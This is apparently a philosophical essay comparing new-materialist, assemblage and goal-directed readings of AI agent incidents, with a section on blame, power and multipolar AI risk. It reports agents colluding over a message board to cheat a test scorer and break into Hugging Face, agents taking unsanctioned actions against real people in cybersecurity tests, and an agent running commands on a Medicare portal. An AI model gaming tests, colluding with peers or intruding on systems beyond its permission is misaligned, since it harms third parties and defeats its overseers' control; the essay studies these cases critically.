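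METR also had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol sort the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour by motive, with more than one motive allowed per agent. Ninety-seven showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Twenty-five were following an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help their peers. These figures are rough because a model did the sorting and METR had no time to check it in detail. METR also points out that the model had taken part in the attack. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something useful. One acknowledged that it was outside the intended scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

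### The agents that did not join

Some 500 agents, about four in ten of those that used the board, did not join the attack, but many of them had no opportunity. Some runs ended before the attack began on 11 July, and some agents found the board only after the attack had wound down. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90 per cent of them quickly joined, though some only briefly, and at most 53 stayed out. METR quotes one outright refusal, by an agent that noticed another agent's uploads, called them malicious activity and decided to avoid them.

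On one reading of the incident, a single system was at work in many places. Nearly all the agents ran on the same weights and shared the goal of getting past the scorer, so in Bostrom's terms they would form one teleological thread. On the assemblage reading, the attack came from the way several things were connected that week: impossible tasks, a mistaken idea about the scorer, a place to leave messages and the sight of other agents at work. None of these would have produced the attack alone. On a third reading, the agents were separate goal-directed systems, each trying to pass its own test, and they cooperated because they all faced the same obstacle. The three readings lead to different predictions about the agents that did not take part.

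| Reading | Agents that never found the board | Agents that read about the attack and stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| One system | They would work on the same project by whatever routes they had | There would be very few, mostly doing other work for the same end |
| Assemblage | They would attempt nothing similar, since nothing connected them | Their tasks, their timing or the messages they read would differ from the joiners' |
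| Many agents with similar goals | They would try to cheat only on their own tasks | They would have a better chance of passing alone, or less to gain from the scorer |

METR's report can't settle the middle column, because its transcripts come from agents that used the board. METR does report that agents with impossible tasks had usually begun looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, which fits the first and third readings better than the second. For the last column, the one-system reading predicts the small number of abstainers, but so does the assemblage reading if nearly every agent on the busy board was reading the same excited messages. The agent that refused counts against the one-system reading, since it treated the attack as somebody else's wrongdoing. A single refusal could be a malfunction, though, and METR found other agents that stuck to their own tasks without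 objecting to anything.

The joiners' behaviour is more informative. Agents repeatedly risked their own tasks to get information for the others, and METR noticed none that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing. This looks like one system sacrificing its parts, though many of the volunteers thought they had already failed, because they had seen the hidden data in a way the scorer would not accept. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Agents that still had a chance of passing could be less generous. The agent that had thought of a risky way to send back information about the scorer reconsidered just before submitting its own task. It put the risk to itself above 10 per cent, judged the benefit to the others too small, and removed the mechanism. Another agent promised to sacrifice its task, tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently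 gave in only when a third told it to honour its commitment.

The agents also didn't trust each other completely. They overwrote each other's work and complained about it. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of 13 July, 19 had published keys for this purpose. One had written that a message might come from an agent "maliciously/spoofing". A single system might need to guard against mix-ups among its parts, but would have no obvious reason to suspect them of malice.

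Bennett's account fits how the board was organised. Power was uneven, since one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, but that agent did not determine the board's direction. The attack grew out of a search that a different agent had started. Early on 12 July, a large share of the runs stopped at once, including all eleven agents that METR ranked as the attack's main coordinators, and the attack weakened considerably. The remaining agents continued some of the effort, and by the 13th, when Hugging Face shut them out, they had turned back to a system inside OpenAI.

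The third reading seems the most accurate, though much of the second also applies. Each agent had a goal that explains what it did, including why it continued after it had the data. The goals were similar because OpenAI had set similar tasks, and the connections between the agents turned hundreds of attempts to pass a test into an attack on another company. In Levin's terms, the board gave the agents a larger reach than any one of them had. The first agent on the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time left, so that the work continued after the first agent's run ended. The theatre's two copies, however, gained no larger goal from sharing a notes file.

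The agents did have more in common than their tasks, as the one-system reading holds. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's finding that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the incident, and researchers told METR that the models had been improvising message boards since May. A researcher also mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. The tendency to look for peers and help them is therefore probably part of the trained model, and it recurs across runs that share no memory. Of everything in these reports, it comes closest to something that persists across contexts, but it is a habit, and the goal it serves can change with the task.

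An experiment could further separate the readings by restarting agents from the moment they read about the attack and changing one thing at a time. If they still joined without their peers' messages, the presence of other agents would matter less than the assemblage reading implies. If they stayed out once they knew they would learn nothing about the scorer from the attack, that would be strong evidence of a goal. METR couldn't run this experiment on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is compatible with either result, since it includes both tighter access and monitoring and changes to how the company trains its models.

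### Ten runs out of 122

The other incident involved agents in separate runs rather than a crowd of agents. From 25 to 28 July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on cybersecurity challenges. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. In August, AISI reported that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that both of Sol's actions happened in a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's. As far as AISI knows, nobody came to harm.

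The overall rate is 8 per cent, but it differs greatly between models. If AISI had divided the runs equally, Mythos 5 would have had about 17, and the nine that crossed the line would be more than half. The weights clearly matter, but they don't determine what happens in a given run, since some runs of the same model crossed the line and others presumably did not. A model picks each word partly by chance, and a slow website or a search that finds nothing can also make two runs diverge.

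The variation in the runs' actions does not show that their aims varied as much. All the runs were assigned the same kind of task, solving a challenge, and a run that found a permitted way to do it did not need a forbidden one. The runs may therefore have pursued the same end by different means, as one expects of a goal-directed system. Alternatively, the ten runs may have wandered off the task altogether, which would be closer to the accidents that Hägele and colleagues expect. One could tell the two apart by checking whether the unsanctioned actions would have helped to solve the challenge, and whether they were more common in runs where the permitted routes had failed.

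Even then, it might be unclear what the agents thought they were doing. According to AISI's technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. An agent that mistook them for characters in an exercise would have the same goal as one that knew they were real, but it would probably stop if someone corrected it.

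Variation between runs also limits how much a test can reveal. If an agent has an 8 per cent chance of misbehaving in each run, a tester who tries ten runs has a more than 40 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour, and even 30 runs would all be clean about one time in twelve. These figures assume the runs are independent. According to Scientific American, some of the agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so runs could build on each other's work even without exchanging messages.

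## Power, danger and responsibility when no single agent is in charge

Nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, and most of the agents that joined it were trying to pass tests of their own. If a similar attack did serious damage, people would want to know who was to blame and who had the power to stop it. Critics of new materialism had been asking both questions for years about climate change, world trade and power cuts. They argue that a theory that spreads agency over everything can't answer either.

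### Whether blame gets lost

Bennett's account of the 2003 blackout left her open to these critics. She wrote that no individual can bear full responsibility for their effects, and that in a world of distributed agency it is a virtue to hesitate before blaming anyone in particular. To the anthropologist Alf Hornborg, this seems to absolve people of responsibility for running their own technologies. In *Los objetos no tienen deseos* (2021), he reads her as assigning some responsibility to the grid itself, and compares the idea to medieval trials of insects for ruining crops.

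The comparison isn't quite fair, because Bennett does not say that the grid bears whatever responsibility the individuals don't. That would follow only if there were a fixed amount of responsibility to divide among the parties. But if two thieves carry a piano down the stairs together, each is guilty of the whole theft, although neither could have lifted it alone. If a storm bursts a badly built dam, the storm bears none of the blame, even though it helped cause the collapse.

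Bennett seems to make the same assumption herself when she concludes from the number of contributors that no individual can bear full responsibility. The piano example shows that this doesn't follow. Her evidence about the grid concerns only how much someone contributed to an outcome, which is a separate question from how far they must answer for it.

She makes two better points in the same chapter. She says that thinking about assemblages gives us more places to look for the sources of a harm. She also suggests that people may be responsible for how they respond to the assemblages they belong to, and for trying to leave the harmful ones. One could hold an engineer to that standard, since an engineer can refuse to connect an untested program to a grid, but it is harder to apply to the 50 million people who only wanted electricity.

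### Whether power gets lost

Hornborg's objection about power is separate from his objection about blame. In *Artifacts have consequences, not agency* (2017), he argues that we can expose exploitative relations between parts of the world only if we keep subjects distinct from objects. His later article explains this through prices. When two countries trade goods worth the same amount of money, one may send far more labour, land or material than it gets back. Market prices make this exchange look equal, so a machine in the richer country looks productive in itself, although it could not run without those imports.

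Hornborg thinks that theories of object agency encourage what Marx called "fetishism", which is treating lifeless things as if they had the properties of living ones. He accepts that money has great causal power but denies that causal power amounts to agency. He also complains that posthumanists, who find agency in so many artefacts, tend to ignore money.

Other critics on the left reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *The Progress of This Storm* (2018), the historian Andreas Malm attributes agency only to beings with intentions, since people have to dig up coal and decide to burn it. New materialists regard the division between mind and matter as an intellectual error. Paul Rekret's *The Head, the Hand, and Matter* (2018) connects that division with the one between people who plan work and people who do it, which a better theory of matter would leave in place. The philosopher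 Susanne Lettow objected in 2016 that new materialists pay too much attention to the nature of matter and too little to social relations of power.

These critics were mostly thinking of coal, ice and machinery, and AI agents don't fit their categories so easily. Hornborg writes that nonliving objects can't take part in the symbolic communication that distinguishes human society. But MJ Rathbun, an AI agent, published an argument against a software maintainer's reason for rejecting its code. Hornborg also borrows the anthropologist Gregory Bateson's comparison between kicking a stone and kicking a dog, and connects agency with the dog's capacity to choose a response. By that standard, an AI agent is closer to the dog. Hornborg could still say that the dog feels the kick and the program doesn't. That difference may well be the right basis for a moral distinction, but it doesn't help predict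 whether the program will find a way around a locked file.

Hornborg's point about trade applies unchanged to AI agents. The theatre's manager pays a monthly fee for an assistant that seems to write letters by itself. She learns nothing from the fee about the electricity, the chips or the work of the people who rated the model's answers during training. Posthumanists such as Celis Bueno and Markelj list such things, but Hornborg would also want to know how much of each the company obtained, from whom, and on what terms.

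### What new materialists reply

Barad can reply that the objection misunderstands the theory by treating agency as something new materialists divide among more and more recipients, until each has too little to matter. For Barad, agency consists in changes to whole arrangements, so nobody has it. In an interview published in 2012, Barad connected agency with the possibility of responding, and said that this requires attention to imbalances of power. Barad also holds people accountable for what the boundaries they draw exclude. A company that defines "the system" as the model's weights, and so never tests the notes file, would have to answer for that choice. But the theory doesn't settle who should answer when a developer, a customer and a regulator have each drawn part of the boundary.

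The dispute is part of a larger one about the Anthropocene, the proposed geological epoch in which human activity shapes the whole planet. Ejsing (2023) distinguishes three versions of it: the "good" Anthropocene that ecomodernists promote, the "bad" one that eco-Marxists criticise and blame on capitalism, and the "uncanny" one of the new materialists. Lars Tønder defends the uncanny version in his book *Power in the Anthropocene*. Muldoon, Apostolidis and colleagues (2025) debate the book in *New materialism and the politics of climate action*, which includes Tønder's reply to his critics.

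Greenland is one of Tønder's main cases. As the ice sheet melts, plants grow on the exposed land. They darken the surface, so it absorbs more heat and warming speeds up. The growth also makes new industries possible, which could help Greenland afford political independence. Tønder treats sea currents, microbes, plants and the weight of the icecap as actors alongside people, and takes the whole assemblage as his unit of analysis.

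Paul Apostolidis asks why anyone needs to call ice an agent to notice these effects. A leader who ignores them may just want economic growth, and then a new concept of power won't help. He calls the assemblage a "catch-all notion" and compares it with the theory of Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist, which gives intellectuals, party leaders and ordinary members different functions in a political movement. Sophia Hatzisavvidou argues that if nonhuman forces share in every disaster, powerful institutions can avoid blame by describing the disaster as natural and unavoidable. She would therefore keep some of the idea that humans are exceptional, at least when it comes to responsibility.

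Tønder answers with an old distinction between *potentia*, the power to do something, and *potestas*, power over someone. He says any analysis needs both, and that new materialists are interested in domination as well as in creative capacities. He doesn't deny that oil companies play a major part in global warming, but oil also runs through homes and dinner tables and creates demands of its own. He thinks we have to follow it there to understand why the companies' business is unsustainable. He also prefers not to begin with a fixed list of agents and institutions, so that he can ask how each of them came to exist.

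This reply refutes the claim that new materialists can't talk about domination, but it relies on a concept of power over others, which the concept of an assemblage doesn't supply. Suppose the theatre's assemblage consists of the manager, the agent, the mailbox and the software company. The manager can switch off the agent but not the reverse, and the company can withdraw the agent from every theatre in the country. We could know every member of the assemblage without knowing any of these facts about who can exclude whom.

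Apostolidis also doubts Tønder's "politics of swarming", in which many dispersed groups bring about change without a fixed command. He can't think of a successful movement that had no leadership at all. The Hugging Face attack weakened once its main coordinators had stopped, which is some evidence for his view, though the loss of many other runs at the same moment may explain part of the decline.

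He does find one use for Tønder's approach. He studies night-shift workers in Amazon's warehouses near Los Angeles, where trucks pollute the air and extreme heat pushes farm work into the night. When he tried to think of the night and the air as exerting power, he felt the workers' situation more strongly but didn't think he understood its causes any better. Bennett similarly describes her own philosophy as a filter for perception.

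### Seeking power without a mind

A follower of Latour might extend the idea of power-seeking to nonhumans of every kind. Latour calls the steps and aims that one can attribute to an actant in a story about what it does its "program of action." A speed bump's program, for example, is to slow cars down. The follower could then say that an actant seeks power whenever it draws others into its program, even if it has no mind or wishes.

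This broad definition covers a guided missile, which draws in satellites and radar stations, and a data protection regulation, which draws in inspectors, lawyers and perhaps foreign companies that find it easier to follow one set of rules everywhere. It also covers an AI agent that collects passwords to finish a task. The definition is a useful reminder that a regulation can gain more influence than any existing program, and can do so almost unnoticed.

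But the missile, the regulation and the planning system would respond differently if the extra power stopped being useful. If the satellite signal no longer helped the missile hit its target, the missile would keep using it unless its designers had foreseen the problem. If more inspectors no longer improved compliance, the regulation would still require them until a legislature changed it. A planning system that learned that a password opened nothing it needed would have no reason to keep trying to get it. This is the same test as the one with the mouse on the ice.

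The missile is an awkward case because it does pursue a goal. Unlike the speed bump, it changes course when the target moves. But it doesn't look for new resources when it loses the ones it has, which is the behaviour that concerns Carlsmith in his argument about power-seeking. An engineer about to cut off a system's network access needs to know whether the system will try to get it back. She can't learn that from a definition that includes missiles, regulations and planners. We could separate them by adding a condition about what each would do after losing its access, but then the wide definition would contribute nothing to the result.

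A similar caution applies to the word "misalignment". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* defines it as AI systems taking actions their users didn't intend. A program can take such actions because it has an aim of its own, because it pursues the user's aim by a method the user would reject, or because it has made a mistake. So an unwanted action by itself isn't evidence of a motive. A series of them might be, if they kept serving the same end after circumstances changed.

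### Dangers that belong to no one agent

Some researchers in AI safety also describe catastrophes without a power-seeking machine. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Andrew Critch describes a scenario he calls the production web. Companies first automate their management. The automated companies grow faster than the others and trade more and more with each other, in deals that people find hard to follow. Directors and governments can't slow them down without losing out to rivals. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need to survive, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, although no company intended to harm anyone.

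Critch calls this kind of process a "robust agent-agnostic process". It is agent-agnostic because it doesn't matter much which agents fill the roles, and robust because the outcome would still happen if some of them behaved differently.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that companies whose staff check every decision by their AI agents have 99 per cent of a market and grow by 5 per cent a year. Companies without such checks have the other 1 per cent and grow by 25 per cent. The ratio of checked to unchecked business is 99 at the start, and each year it shrinks by a factor of 1.05/1.25 = 0.84. After n years it is

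99 × 0.84ⁿ

which is below 1 after 27 years, so the unchecked companies then have most of the market. If a campaigner persuades half of them to introduce checks at the start, the ratio begins at 199 and falls below 1 after 31 years. All that persuasion has bought four years. A rule that removed the unchecked companies' advantage in growth would keep the ratio at 99 for good.

This market differs from the heavily loaded grid in the blackout example, whose relays kept disconnecting lines after disconnection had begun to protect the city. If checks became profitable, companies with checks would take over instead. The market therefore adapts to what makes companies grow, even if nobody is pursuing that result for the market as a whole. It behaves somewhat like a goal-directed system, because competition replaces the members that don't fit. The term "assemblage" describes the market accurately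 but leaves out this replacement, which explains why changing one company does so little.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need humans. A state that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep them reasonably content. A state that lives on oil revenue has less reason, and one whose income and administration come from AI might have less still. People would lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked. The losses could also reinforce each other, for example if companies that no longer needed workers used their wealth to change the laws that protect workers.

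Hornborg and Apostolidis could welcome much of this account, because it concerns what people can withhold. A strike works when a company can't run without the strikers. A list of a warehouse's actants would include both workers and robots before and after automation, if the company kept a few workers. The list would not show the change in how much trouble the workers could cause by leaving.

In the third account, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and colleagues consider whether the general ability that researchers expect from a single very advanced system might first appear among many narrower agents that pass tasks to one another. One agent might find documents, another analyse figures and a third write programs. Anyone who tested them separately could conclude that none was dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues propose confining such agents to controlled markets,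 where each has an identity and a reputation and people can audit their dealings.

The Hugging Face incident partly illustrates this. Its agents all had similar skills, so they weren't a patchwork of specialists. But OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and together they did what few of them would probably have attempted alone. An audit of the places where agents could leave messages would have been more useful than another test of a single agent.

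Critch's production web looks much like the assemblages that Bennett and DeLanda describe. The whole has powers that its parts lack, no member directs it, and removing one member may change little. An assemblage theorist who describes the web this way is renaming what Critch has already explained. His explanation is also more specific, since it makes the testable prediction that a rule for everyone will work better than persuading companies one by one.

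The theory adds more when a danger depends on something that a model of the market leaves out. Before the 2003 blackout, someone who looked only at competing companies and their incentives could have missed the shortage of reactive power, because it was a fact about alternating current as well as about contracts. Bennett noticed it because she thought electricity deserved as much attention as the companies. For a network of AI agents, the corresponding question is what they all depend on that nobody pays for. One possible answer is open-source software maintained by a few volunteers, such as Scott Shambaugh.

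### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an AI agent obtained non-public files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was an internal OpenAI model without the safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), its task was to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time, it turned to a portal for Medicare statistics.

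OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the portal's server through the public reporting page, without a password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or set up continuing access.

The agent's move from one institution to the other looks like a change of means to the same end, but it is only one change, and a habit of trying the next relevant website would also have produced it. There is less evidence of power-seeking. The agent gained an ability it wasn't supposed to have and apparently used it to look for an answer, but an agent that wanted power for later use would have had a reason to keep its access. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent kept its access, although this is the company's account of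 its own agent.

Assemblage theory is good at showing how many things had to come together for the breach to happen, including a model without safeguards, a question about spending, an institute whose data the agent couldn't reach, and a server that accepted instructions from strangers. The delay that followed also had several causes. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using a public address for reporting security problems. The agency's staff found the message at 2.12 the following afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

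The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public later that month. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that he criticised OpenAI's response. On 6 October a parliamentary committee on AI questioned the company in Sydney. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, who began by apologising.

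Kwon accepted that the breach should not have happened, but he had to answer mainly for OpenAI's silence afterwards. He told the committee that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone. When members asked why it had not gone straight to ministers, he said its staff had seen a technical problem and looked for technical people to discuss it with, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Jo Briskey, who chairs the committee, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

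The committee called the company that had built and run the agent and had kept quiet about the result. Nobody tried to question the agent, and the committee could tell whom to call without deciding whether the agent had intentions or how much of the breach it had caused. This counts against the fear that blame disappears once people admit that many things contributed. It also fits Timaite and Castelle's view that accountability depends on social relations. Responsibility for the 29-day delay between 12 August and the email is easy to assign under any theory, because the agent had no part in the delay.

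Responsibility for the breach itself is harder to assign. Kwon called it accidental, and press reports described the agent as "rogue", which suggests that it had escaped the company's control. Both descriptions are compatible with an apology, but they distance the company somewhat from the act. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. He was right that the server's weakness was one of the causes, and Bennett would tell us to examine it. But because his company's agent committed the breach, his advice can sound like an attempt to shift responsibility.

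The case may be harder for a criminal court than it was for the committee. Information Age reports that the Australian government is considering whether the breach broke the country's laws. Offences of unauthorised access usually require that somebody meant to gain access and knew they weren't entitled to it. Perhaps nobody at OpenAI met both conditions, and a court can't try the agent. A duty to take care, or a duty to report, would avoid this difficulty because a company can fail in either without intending any particular break-in. Such duties can keep people responsible for effects that nobody planned, as Hatzisavvidou asks.

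Australian officials had to account for themselves too. In November, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready to.

The documents also help to show where the power lay. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The company had the records of what its agents had done, and it decided when Services Australia would learn about them. It says it is now examining about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using its own models and around 7,000 dedicated processors, at a cost of more than 500,000 US dollars a day. It has informed more than 100 organisations around the world. A flat list of actants would include both OpenAI's records and the inbox at Services Australia,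 but only OpenAI could use what it had to keep the other side in ignorance, which is power in the sense of Tønder's *potestas*.

OpenAI told the committee that it would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches. That may be sincere, and it also makes commercial sense, for a reason Critch's argument suggests. If one company voluntarily reports its agents' break-ins, it alone gets the bad publicity, and its rivals have a reason to look less carefully. A duty on every company would remove most of that disadvantage, but it would still rely on the companies to search their own records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites, but the committee can't check this without the transcripts.
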